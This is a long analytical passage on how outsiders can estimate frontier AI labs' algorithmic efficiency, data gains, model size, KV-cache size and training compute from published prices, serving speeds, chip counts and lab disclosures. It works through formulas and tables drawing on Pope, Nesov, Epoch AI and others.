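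The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the trend line covers about five orders of magnitude with no LSTM data. As a rough calculation, if the advantage rises from 6.3× to 26× as compute rises thirtyfold, it grows as compute to the power 0.42, which gives about 5,200× at 10^22 FLOP. An exponent a quarter smaller would give about 1,400×. Gundlach and colleagues tried changes of this size and found that the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the gain, but the total is uncertain. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have done better, since researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs.

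If better methods help more when a developer has more compute, the contributions of methods and compute are hard to separate even in principle. When two developers use the same published design, the one with more chips would gain more from it, and an outsider comparing their results might attribute the difference to secret methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is more compute to use them on. In that case, a developer with no prospect of larger runs would gain nothing by learning a lab's newest method.

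The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all with the same design. The models' efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, entirely because the runs get larger, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×. The public has used Transformers since 2017, so a rate that includes the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM overstates how quickly a lab pulls away from the best published recipe.

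### Better data

Scale can't explain all of the progress, because models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the likelier reason. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the best-known statement of this view, points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a lot of synthetic maths, code and question-answering text close to what the benchmarks test, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web pages. Millidge called the argument "just vibes" and suggested testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

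Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) ran much the same experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset, then trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was worth 12×, and moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model, was worth 3.7×.

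The balance between data and model design could be quite different for a frontier lab. Patel and Han note that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare, whereas a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Many changes to model design also help mainly at large scale, by keeping training stable or fitting a model into memory, and an experiment with 10^19 FLOP doesn't measure those benefits. The experiment shows that data can matter more than design, but because its recipes and datasets were all public, it can't show how much the labs' private data helps.

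*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar view from rougher estimates. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on one set of tests but cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2's roughly $43,000. The post's guesses are that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this, better learning algorithms for 5×, better use of the hardware for 2.5× and better data for 8×. These guesses were chosen to multiply to 600, but they show that a 600-fold fall in cost is compatible with fairly modest progress in algorithms.

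If most progress comes from data, a lab's lead may be harder to copy than you would expect from its algorithms alone, because data leaks less easily than algorithms.

### Whether the gains multiply

The combined gain from several efficiency improvements tends to be smaller than the product of their separate gains, although the formula for effective compute can lead people to multiply them. Gundlach and colleagues measured each of their improvements separately, and the gains multiplied to 21.7×, but a model with all of them was only 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM. Patel and Han found that newer data and newer recipes together gave a gain of 1.57× a year. That is about 15× over six years, while the separate gains of 12× and 3.7× multiply to 44×. In both experiments the combined gain was about a third of the product, so an analyst who multiplies the gains from a lab's rumoured tricks will probably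 overestimate the lab's efficiency.

Gains may also fail to carry over from one year to the next. Suppose a lab finds a better filter for web text in one year, a better way to train on short maths problems in the next, and a better way to train on long programming tasks in the third, each of which triples its efficiency. The lab is 27 times as efficient only if all three gains still apply. But its models may now be so large that they need all the text it can find, which makes the filter useless, and customers may no longer care about short maths problems. Only the last gain would then help the model it is currently training. Cheaper chips are different, since a dollar buys more compute whatever the lab does with it.

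The best-known improvements have lasted. The Transformer still beats the LSTM, the lesson of Chinchilla still holds for getting the lowest loss from a training budget, and reinforcement learning on reasoning will probably keep helping. Improvements to data and to benchmark performance look less likely to last, and Patel and Han's point about filtering supports that. So gains in architecture generally seem safer to carry forward over several years than gains in data. The difference matters much less for a six-month lead in methods, because few improvements go out of date that quickly.

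People can also count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this includes work that keeps larger clusters running well. Say a lab uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, falls to 40% because of delays between them, and then gets back to 60% through better engineering. Its engineers might call that a 1.5× gain. An outsider whose compute estimate already assumes that the lab always runs at 60% would count the gain twice by including the 1.5× as well. The post acknowledges that Amodei knows far more about training, and he may be including gains that outsiders can't see.

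### What distillation adds

Distillation produces some of the largest apparent gains in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, using about 3% of the compute, which looks like a more than thirtyfold gain.

DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 show what such a number leaves out. The version with 32 billion parameters came close to R1 on the AIME problems after training on about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. One pass through that text takes

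6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1 itself. But DeepSeek started from a Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had already trained. If Alibaba used the 18 trillion tokens that it used for the 72-billion-parameter version, pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as the whole of R1. Distillation saved almost all the cost of teaching the model to reason and none of the cost of pre-training. DeepSeek also had to build R1 first.

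Distillation keeps improving small models as the largest ones improve, even if the technique never changes, because a better teacher makes a better student of the same size. In the discussion under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the post's author gave this reason in reply to a commenter who argued that distillation helps only once, when developers first adopt it.

How researchers treat distilled models therefore has a large effect on their estimates. Ho and colleagues left out the models they knew were distilled, though developers often don't disclose this. Scher kept them in, because anyone trying to catch up will use the best teacher available. Including them makes sense for predicting when a capability will become cheap. It can be badly misleading for judging the labs' methods, because distillation can make a developer look extremely efficient even if its methods are no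 better than anyone else's.

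## What do prices, speed and serving hardware reveal about a model?

A closed model's price, speed and the chips it runs on give outsiders a rough idea of how large it is and how it handles long texts. Companies can hide a model's size, but they have to publish its price, customers can time its answers, and chipmakers publish what their chips can do. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three, and they reveal very little about how a company trained the model.

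Reiner Pope, who used to design AI chips at Google and now runs a chip startup called MatX, taught the method at a blackboard in April 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*. (The host, Dwarkesh Patel, has invested in MatX.)

### How long one pass takes

A model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token takes one pass through the model, in which the chips multiply numbers representing the latest token by the parameters and reread the KV cache for all the earlier tokens. Companies batch many users' requests together, so each pass produces one token for every user in the batch.

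Two things take time in a pass: doing the calculations and reading data from memory. The chips do both at once, so the pass lasts as long as the slower one:

pass time = the larger of compute time and memory time

compute time = B × N_active ÷ F

memory time = (N_total + B × L × k) ÷ M

B is the number of users in the batch. N_active and N_total are the numbers of active and total parameters in a mixture of experts. F is the number of calculations the chips do per second, and M is the number of bytes they read from memory per second. L is the length of each user's text so far, in tokens, and k is the size of the KV cache in bytes per token. The formulas count one byte per parameter.

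Compute time depends only on the active parameters, because each token uses only some of the experts. But the chips have to read all the parameters, because thousands of users together need nearly every expert. The formulas leave out network delays and some smaller calculations, so they give a minimum time.

The chips read the parameters once per pass, however many users share it. A company that served one user at a time would pay for the whole read to produce a single token, which Pope says could make each token a thousand times as expensive. The other two costs, the calculations and the KV cache, grow with every user added, so a larger batch doesn't reduce them per token.

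### The efficient batch

A company gets the most from its chips when the calculations and the reading take equally long. Ignoring the KV cache for now, that happens when

B × N_active ÷ F = N_total ÷ M,

which rearranges to

B = (F ÷ M) × (N_total ÷ N_active).

F ÷ M is about 300 FLOP per byte on most AI chips, and Pope says it has stayed fairly stable over several generations. The efficient batch is therefore about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, Pope assumed 32 of 256 experts are active, which gives a ratio of 8 and a batch of 2,400. DeepSeek's own parameter counts (671 billion total, 37 billion active) give a ratio of 18 and a batch of about 5,400. Pope advises doubling or tripling the result anyway, because real systems are less efficient than the formulas assume.

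Model size cancels out of this calculation, so a company's batch size would not reveal how large its model is. The result does help in interpreting prices. A chip takes roughly 15 to 20 milliseconds to read all its memory, and Pope's rule of thumb is to start a pass about that often. With 2,000 users in a batch and 64 passes a second, a system produces 128,000 tokens a second, about a thousandth of the traffic that Pope remembers Google announcing for Gemini. A fairly small company can fill batches of that size, so a large lab's low prices probably don't come just from having more users to share the cost.

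Prices for extra speed are more informative. Dwarkesh Patel mentions coding tools that charge six times the normal price for tokens at 2.5 times the normal speed, which Pope explains mainly by smaller batches. One can work out roughly what this implies. A pass at 2.5 times the speed takes 0.4 of the normal time. If each token costs six times as much, the batch must be 0.4 ÷ 6, or one fifteenth, of its normal size. Call the share of a normal pass spent reading parameters w and the share spent on the users' own data u. If memory is the limit in both cases, then

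w + u = 1 and w + u ÷ 15 = 0.4,

so u is about 0.64 and w about 0.36. On these assumptions no price could buy more than 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8 times, the normal speed, because the chips still have to read the parameters for a single user. The calculation fails if the higher price includes a higher profit, or if the fast version also uses a trick such as guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together.

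### Gemini's price step and the KV cache

Google charges $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the prompt has up to 200,000 tokens. For longer prompts, it charges $4 and $18. Pope suggests the price rises near the length at which reading the KV cache starts to take longer than the calculations. The KV cache grows with every token, while the compute time for a token hardly depends on the length of the text.

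At the point where the two times are equal, and with a batch so large that the time spent on parameters is negligible,

B × N_active ÷ F = B × L × k ÷ M.

The batch size cancels, which leaves

k = N_active ÷ (300 × L).

Pope guessed that the model has 100 billion active parameters. With L at 200,000 tokens, k would be 10^11 ÷ (300 × 200,000), or about 1,700 bytes per token.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the guess about the parameters and on how precisely the chips calculate. Pope worked out the figure of 300 for numbers stored in four bits, or half a byte. Chips calculate about twice as fast with four-bit numbers as with one-byte numbers, but they read no more bytes per second. This doesn't change the efficient batch, because each parameter also takes up half the space. But the chips can then do about 600 calculations for each byte of KV cache they read, which halves the estimate.

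| Active parameters | KV cache per token at 300 FLOP per byte | At 600 FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 37 billion | 0.6 KB | 0.3 KB |
| 100 billion | 1.7 KB | 0.8 KB |
| 300 billion | 5 KB | 2.5 KB |
| 1 trillion | 17 KB | 8 KB |

Pope checked that about 2 KB per token is possible. A typical model might store 8 sets of 128 numbers, twice over, for each token. At one byte per number that is 2 KB, but only if all the model's layers share one KV cache. If each of 100 layers kept its own, the cache would take about 200 KB per token, and a model with 100 billion active parameters would reach the crossover at only about 1,600 tokens. So if Pope's reading of the price is right, Google must be using some method that greatly shrinks the KV cache or avoids reading most of it. The method need not be secret. Character.AI, a chatbot company, has described sharing the cache across layers, Google's open-weight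 Gemma models do something similar, and DeepSeek has published a way for each token to read only part of the cache.

There are three reasons to doubt that the step marks the crossover, though. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide for software developers, lists a step at 200,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro too. Two models with different designs would be unlikely to reach the crossover at the same length, so Google may just have kept a round number. The input price also doubles at the step while the output price rises by only half, whereas the formulas imply that long texts should raise the cost of output more than the cost of input. Finally, Google charges the same rate at any length for its smaller Flash models, although a smaller model should normally reach the crossover sooner.

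Google's price for storing a KV cache is another reason for caution. Google charges $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 1.7 KB each, those tokens would take up 1.7 GB, or about 0.6% of the 288 GB on one of Nvidia's newest chips. Pope estimates that a chip rents for around $2 an hour, so the space would cost about one cent an hour. Either the KV cache is far larger than 1.7 KB per token, or the storage price has very little to do with the cost of memory.

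### Why output costs more than input

Output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens on Gemini 3.1 Pro and five times as much on its successor, Gemini 4 Argon. Pope remembers a typical gap of three to five times. Output costs more because the model generates only one token per user in each pass, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. With a prompt, the chips can process many tokens in one pass and read the parameters and the KV cache once for all of them, so calculation limits the speed instead.

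If prices follow costs, a fivefold gap means that chips use about a fifth as much of their calculating power when writing as when reading a prompt. This is hard to reconcile with Pope's reading of the price step. If the KV cache becomes the limit only above 200,000 tokens, then below that length calculation speed also limits output, and an output token should cost about the same as an input token. Google charges six times as much for output, so at least one of these prices must depend on something other than the two times in the formulas.

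Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a company can keep the price of output at five or six times the price of input by raising the maximum length of text it accepts, because the cost of generating output depends on the average length of the texts. Nesov thinks output must cost at least two to three times as much as input on big models, and that companies choose the rest of the gap.

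Cached input, which the provider has already processed and stored, costs a tenth as much as fresh input on Gemini 3.1 Pro and a twentieth as much on Argon. A discount makes sense because loading the KV cache is cheaper than recalculating it, but the size of the discount is hard to interpret. Latent Space (2026), an AI newsletter, reported that Anthropic cut the price of reading cached tokens by 75% when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and left its other prices unchanged. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to store the data, or it may have wanted more customers with long sessions.

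### From memory to the largest model

Chips in the same scale-up domain, which may be a box of eight chips or a whole rack, have links fast enough to act almost as one machine. The domain's size matters for a mixture of experts because engineers put different experts on different chips, and any chip may need to send tokens to any other. According to Pope, links between racks are about eight times slower than links within a rack. If a layer of experts spans two racks, about half its traffic has to use the slower links.

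In late 2025 Nesov argued from this that memory limits the size of a company's main model. The parameters and the users' KV caches have to fit into the memory of one domain, or a few, and the company needs enough of those systems to serve all its customers. Nvidia's older eight-chip boxes, including those with H100s, have less than 1.5 TB of memory. Its 72-chip NVL72 racks have 14 to 20 TB, but few companies had many of them at the time. The smallest group of Google's Ironwood chips has 50 TB. A company could train a very large model and still be unable to offer it to all its customers at a reasonable speed and price.

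Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, turned this into a calculation based on a target speed. Suppose customers should get up to 80 tokens a second, and the system produces three tokens per pass by guessing ahead. Then a pass can last at most 3 ÷ 80 seconds, or 37.5 milliseconds. A company can split a model's layers over a chain of domains, but each token must go through the whole chain, and every extra domain adds memory to read.

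If parameters fill half the memory and KV caches the other half, a pass through N domains takes (N + 1) ÷ 2 times as long as reading one domain's whole memory. An H100 takes 20 milliseconds to read its memory, so a pass would take 30 milliseconds through two boxes and 40 through three, which is too slow. Two boxes have 1.28 TB of memory, half of which holds about 1.3 trillion parameters at four bits each.

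| System | Memory per domain | Time to read it | Longest chain | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 box | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion parameters |
| H200 box | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

These limits are generous, because they ignore network delays. Nesov thinks they mattered most in 2024, when the labs had enough compute to train a model with about 4 trillion parameters but no system that could serve one quickly. This would help explain why models grew so little in the years after GPT-4, which was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters.

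*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, emphasises money and compute instead. Companies had to divide their compute between pre-training, post-training and serving customers, and for about a year larger pre-training runs were not the best use of it. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different forecasts, because a company that buys bigger racks is no longer bound by Nesov's limit and still has to divide its compute.

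### Capacity or bandwidth?

DeepSeek does not fit the memory argument well. It reported that the smallest group of chips it used for the writing stage of V3 had 320 GPUs, in 40 separate boxes. If these were H800s, with 80 GB each, the group had 25.6 TB of memory, about as much as one or two NVL72 racks. DeepSeek had therefore spread its experts over many small domains and still served the model cheaply.

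Nesov accepts that DeepSeek is an exception but doubts that the largest models could follow it. Tokens have to cross the slow network twice in every layer, or 120 times per pass in a model with 60 layers. If each crossing took a tenth of a millisecond (an invented figure), they would add 12 milliseconds, about a third of the 37.5 that Nesov allows.

Pope doesn't think capacity is the main problem either, because a company can always fit the parameters by splitting the layers over more racks. This doesn't reduce the KV cache on each chip, since the company has to serve more users at once to keep all the racks busy. A larger domain adds memory bandwidth, because all its chips read their share of the parameters at the same time, whereas racks in a chain take turns. Each new generation of chips reads memory perhaps 1.5 to 2 times faster, while Nvidia's move from boxes of 8 chips to racks of 72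 multiplied the number reading in parallel by nine.

The difference is large for a model of 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 TB at four bits each. Sixteen H100 boxes have room for it, but each box reads only 32 TB a second. Because the boxes work in turn, reading the whole model takes 5 ÷ 32 seconds, or about 156 milliseconds. That limits them to at most 19 tokens a second for each user, even at three tokens per pass. A single GB200 rack reads about 580 TB a second, so it needs only about 9 milliseconds. A company can therefore offer a very large model on older hardware, but the model will be slow and expensive.

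This also lets an outsider estimate a model's maximum size from its speed. Nesov estimates that a model trained on the scale of GPT-4.5 would ideally have had about 7 trillion parameters. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 before it had many large racks, so serving a model that size would have required a chain of five boxes of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each pass would have taken 68 milliseconds, which allows at most 44 tokens per second. If customers got more tokens per second than that, the model was smaller or OpenAI was using better hardware than Nesov assumed.

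Patel wondered whether Google's larger domains explained why Gemini had seemed ahead in pre-training. Pope thought they could have helped but would not separate their effect from that of better data and model designs.

### How Nesov's predictions turned out

In a late-2025 version of the argument, Nesov predicted that OpenAI would have to keep the relatively small GPT-5 as its main model until the middle or end of 2026, because OpenAI depended on Nvidia's racks. Nesov thought it might release a larger model sooner, but only at a high price or with tight usage limits. This was roughly right. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April at $5 per million input tokens, four times the price of GPT-5.1, and released GPT-6 Astra by the autumn. Nesov reads the higher price as a sign of a larger model, but OpenAI could also have charged more because customers would pay more for a better model.

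Another prediction was that Google and Anthropic would have main models with tens of trillions of parameters at the end of 2026 or soon after, helped by about a gigawatt of Ironwood chips. Neither company has published a size. In August, Latent Space reported estimates of 3 to 7 trillion for Claude Fable, when the largest open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, had 2 to 3 trillion. Nesov estimated about 10 trillion for the largest models of 2026, based mainly on training compute, and later 10 to 20 trillion for Fable 5 and Astra. The estimates for Fable therefore run from 3 to 20 trillion, and even the top of that range only just reaches "tens of trillions".

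A model's price doesn't reveal its total number of parameters. In a large batch the users share the cost of reading the parameters, so the price depends mostly on the active parameters, and a company could add many more experts without charging much more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) instead estimates a closed model's size from how many obscure facts it has memorized. Earlier studies found that models store between 2 and 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model that held a trillion bits would have between 280 and 500 billion parameters. But how much a model memorizes also depends on how often each fact came up in training, which outsiders don't know.

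The memory argument was least useful for predicting which company would lead, because hardware limits what a company can serve but many other things can go wrong. Google had the best hardware for large models, yet in September it dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June. When Gemini 4 Argon came out in October, CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* described it as an attempt to regain ground after months of delays and a leadership shake-up.

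The 2026 calculation undercuts Nesov's earlier expectation that OpenAI would fall behind again after 2026 and stay behind until 2028 or 2029 because Nvidia's racks would be too small for the next generation of models. It puts the limit for a chain of Nvidia's Rubin racks at 83 trillion parameters in 2027, when Nesov expects the largest models to have about 30 trillion. Nesov now thinks training compute will be a tighter limit than serving hardware from 2028.

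### What stays hidden

All the estimates from prices assume that a company charges roughly what a token costs. Pope argues that competition pushes prices toward costs, since rivals can undercut a company that charges much more. His argument is more convincing when several companies sell similar models than when one has a clear lead. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's gross margin on Claude Mythos 5 may be above 70%, at a price of $10 per million input tokens. A 70% margin would mean a cost of $3. If competition then cut the margin to 40%, the price would fall to $5, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that the model had half as many active parameters.

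Argon shows how far the price of one model can vary. Google launched it at $2 per million input tokens and announced that the rate would double after 30 November. It charges half the standard rate for work that can wait and 1.8 times that rate for priority service. A million input tokens could therefore cost $1 in November or $7.20 in December. Google also gives away some use of its smaller models and gets data in return, which it uses to improve its products.

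Price lists can also become less informative. Argon has a single rate for texts of any length and no charge for storing a cache, so its price list lacks the two figures that outsiders could use to estimate the KV cache of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The same is happening to the interfaces that software developers use. Some companies used to return token probabilities, which show how likely the model thought each possible next token was. These carry much more information than the text alone, and they are the closest most outsiders can get to measuring how well a closed model predicts text. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Google provided them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that Anthropic had never provided them for Claude. OpenAI still provided them for GPT-5.4, but a request for them from GPT-6 Astra returned an error in *Jev-as-a-Judge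 for RAG Claim Verification* (2026). In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026), only 46 of the 105 model setups tested returned probabilities, and the sample included many open-weight models.

Claude Opus 5 also rejects the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). Researchers must use Anthropic's default, which makes it harder to run closed and open models under the same conditions.

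We could know a model's exact size and still not know how it was trained. Nesov thinks OpenAI built GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 on the same pre-trained base. If so, all three have about the same number of parameters and need about the same memory and time per token. Yet o3 and GPT-5.1 can solve problems that GPT-4o could not, and that difference would come from OpenAI's post-training, which changes the parameters' values but not their number.

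## What do chips, data centres and published charts reveal about training?

Companies announce how many chips they have more readily than anything else about training, and outsiders can use that number to estimate the most compute a lab could have put into a run. It is harder to find out how the lab used the chips, so outsiders have to guess at costs or rely on the few charts that labs publish. Labs have occasionally disclosed the real figures later, and in the two clearest cases the outside estimates were at least about three times too high.

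### From chips to FLOP

The basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on useful work. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) perform

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Nesov gives the same figure for the largest runs of 2024, and has made similar estimates for the systems before and after them.

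| Year | Model or system | Estimated run | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100s (GPT-4.5, Grok 3) | 3 × 10^26 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 4 × 10^27 | $22–35 billion |

On these figures, compute has grown about 14-fold every two years, and the latest step cost about six times as much as the one before. Nesov doubts that companies can sustain this growth, because at this rate a system would cost $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. If spending stopped growing, cheaper hardware alone would increase compute only about 2.2-fold every two years.

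A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of its calculations. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the 2024 figure doubles if a lab trained in 8 bits. Utilisation is also uncertain, but two open-weight developers have disclosed enough to check it. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* goes through the numbers for DeepSeek-V3, and Willison gives the chip-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The compute in the table is 6 × active parameters × tokens.

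| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.7 million | 30.8 million |
| Assumed peak speed per chip | 1.5 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 10^15 (16-bit) |
| Utilisation | 23% | 33% |
| Estimate if one assumes 40% | 5.8 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^25 |

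Assuming 40% would overstate DeepSeek's run by a factor of 1.8 and Meta's by 1.2.

DeepSeek's utilisation was low because V3 is a mixture of experts, and the chips spent much of their time sending tokens to experts on other chips. Epoch AI estimates that if all this traffic had used the slow links between boxes, sending the tokens to the experts once would have taken 11 days. Returning the results and repeating both steps for the learning step could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this partly by training the model to use experts on nearby chips together. A lab with a better solution gets more FLOP from the same chips, and outsiders who assume a standard utilisation will miss the gain.

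### Why the result is a ceiling

The formula gives the compute of a run that used all the chips for the whole period, but labs rarely have all their chips free because they need them for experiments, pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research compute budget on final runs in 2024. If a lab used 100,000 H100s for a year and gave the same share to final runs, those runs would total about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half the compute of one 90-day run on all the chips.

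Reinforcement learning lowers the figure further, because the chips often wait for memory while the model generates its attempts. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning (1 to 10% in their appendix) and 15 to 35% for pre-training. If the lab in the first example pre-trains for 45 days at 40% utilisation and then does reinforcement learning for 45 days at 10%, the total falls from 3.1 × 10^26 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, although the chips are in use throughout.

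For DeepSeek, the ceiling is far too high. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, for trading, serving models, training and research. Running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, 20,000 chips could perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 19 times what DeepSeek used to train V3 on 2,048 of them.

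A ceiling can still rule out estimates that are too high. The MIT study of "secret sauce" used a figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, that would take just over three years, or about a year and a half with 8-bit numbers. OpenAI would have needed many more chips than Nesov thinks it had, so the figure is probably several times too high.

An estimate for GPT-6 Astra fits the hardware better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports the New York Times' figure of nearly 10^27 calculations, about a quarter of Nesov's ceiling for the whole Abilene site. OpenAI's stated minimum of 100,000 GPUs for Astra is between a fifth and a quarter of the chips Nesov expected at Abilene. By the same arithmetic, that many chips would perform 8 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. The agreement is weaker evidence if the newspaper based its figure on the same number of chips.

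### Anthropic used less than its hardware allowed

In late 2025 Nesov thought that Claude Opus 4.5 was plausibly about as large as the 2024 training systems allowed, and that Anthropic had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If so, pre-training alone would have taken about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has since published a statement that its frontier models for the most part used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. An Anthropic researcher confirmed that this includes reinforcement learning. Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, which leaves room for Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 to have used more. Nesov also concluded that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, probably used less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the earlier estimate was at least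 three times too high for Opus 4.5.

Anyone who overestimates the compute used to train a model will underestimate how efficient the lab's methods are. Suppose an outsider estimates that a lab trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a public recipe would need 6 × 10^26 to match its test scores. The lab's methods then seem twice as efficient as public ones. If the lab actually used 10^26, they are six times as efficient. If the lab then used all its chips for its next training run, the outsider's forecast of the new model's scores would be too low.

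The disclosure also matters for regulation. backslashN worries that many proposed international agreements depend on monitoring large clusters, which would not help much if developers can build frontier models with modest compute. A legal threshold of 10^26 operations, like California's, would not cover most of these Claude models.

### Estimating the training data from the cost of serving

Pope estimates how much text a lab trained on, without knowing anything about its chips, by assuming that the lab spends about as much on training as on serving. Training a smaller model for longer raises the cost of training and lowers the cost of serving, and the total is often lowest at about the point where the two are equal. Pope told Patel that this is a heuristic and that he had not derived it from the scaling laws. If both costs follow power laws, it is exact only if they change at the same rate.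 If serving costs fell half as fast as training costs rose, the cheapest plan would be to spend twice as much on serving as on training.

Pope applied the idea to pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving, with a third of the cost for each. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about 2. He also assumed that chips are about 30% as efficient at generating text as at pre-training. Setting the cost of pre-training equal to the cost of serving gives

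6 × N × D_pre = 2 × N × D_serve ÷ 0.3,

where N is the number of active parameters, D_pre is the number of pre-training tokens and D_serve is the number of tokens the model handles for customers. N cancels, so D_pre is about 1.1 times D_serve. The same calculation for reinforcement learning gives a ratio between 1.1 and 3.3, depending on how many of the model's attempts the lab trains on. Pope used 1.5 and concluded that all three token counts are about equal.

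Pope then estimated how many tokens a model serves before it is replaced. He guessed that a lab handles 500 million tokens a second, divided that by ten because the lab sells several models, and assumed that each model lasts two months. Fifty million tokens a second for two months is about 260 trillion tokens, which he rounded to 200 trillion. Patel had heard a rumour of 150 trillion pre-training tokens for a frontier model. The Chinchilla rule recommends only 2 trillion for a model with 100 billion active parameters, so the lab would be training on about 100 times as much.

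One objection to this estimate is that Pope's formula treats every token as output, which takes more compute than input, although his traffic figure comes from Google's announcements, which probably count both. Most traffic is input. For example, Nesov points out that input made up 98% of the tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models.

One can redo the calculation assuming that 98% of tokens are input. If the chips process a prompt as efficiently as they pre-train, an input token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, with nothing added for time the chips spend waiting. Some of the input will also come from the KV cache, which takes even less compute. The last row of the table assumes that nine tenths of the input is cached and takes a tenth as much compute. The last two columns compare the result with the Chinchilla rule, including for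 a larger model with 300 billion active parameters, which needs 6 trillion tokens under the rule.

| How the calculation treats 200 trillion serving tokens | Pre-training tokens | Multiple of Chinchilla, 100 billion active | Multiple of Chinchilla, 300 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cost as much as output (Pope) | 200 trillion | 100 | 33 |
| 98% input | 70 trillion | 35 | 12 |
| 98% input, mostly cached | 17 trillion | 8 | 3 |

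The result therefore ranges from 3 to 100 times the Chinchilla amount, so we can't tell from it whether labs exceed the rule by a little or a lot. OpenAI's EU summary for Astra reports "more than 10 trillion tokens", which is consistent with every row.

The hardware estimates narrow the range slightly. Pre-training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 200 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 100,000 H100s could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A model with 100 billion active parameters would still take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on the same number of tokens, more than Anthropic's total for most of its recent models. On 70 trillion tokens, the smaller model would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

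Other corrections would raise the estimate. Labs can build several models on one pre-trained base, as Nesov thinks OpenAI has done. If three successive releases share a base and each handles 200 trillion tokens, it is worth spending three times as much on the base as it would be for one release. On the other hand, Pope notes that a lab may have to abandon a model soon after training, so it should count on somewhat less traffic than it hopes for.

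### How much reinforcement learning separates o1, o3 and GPT-5?

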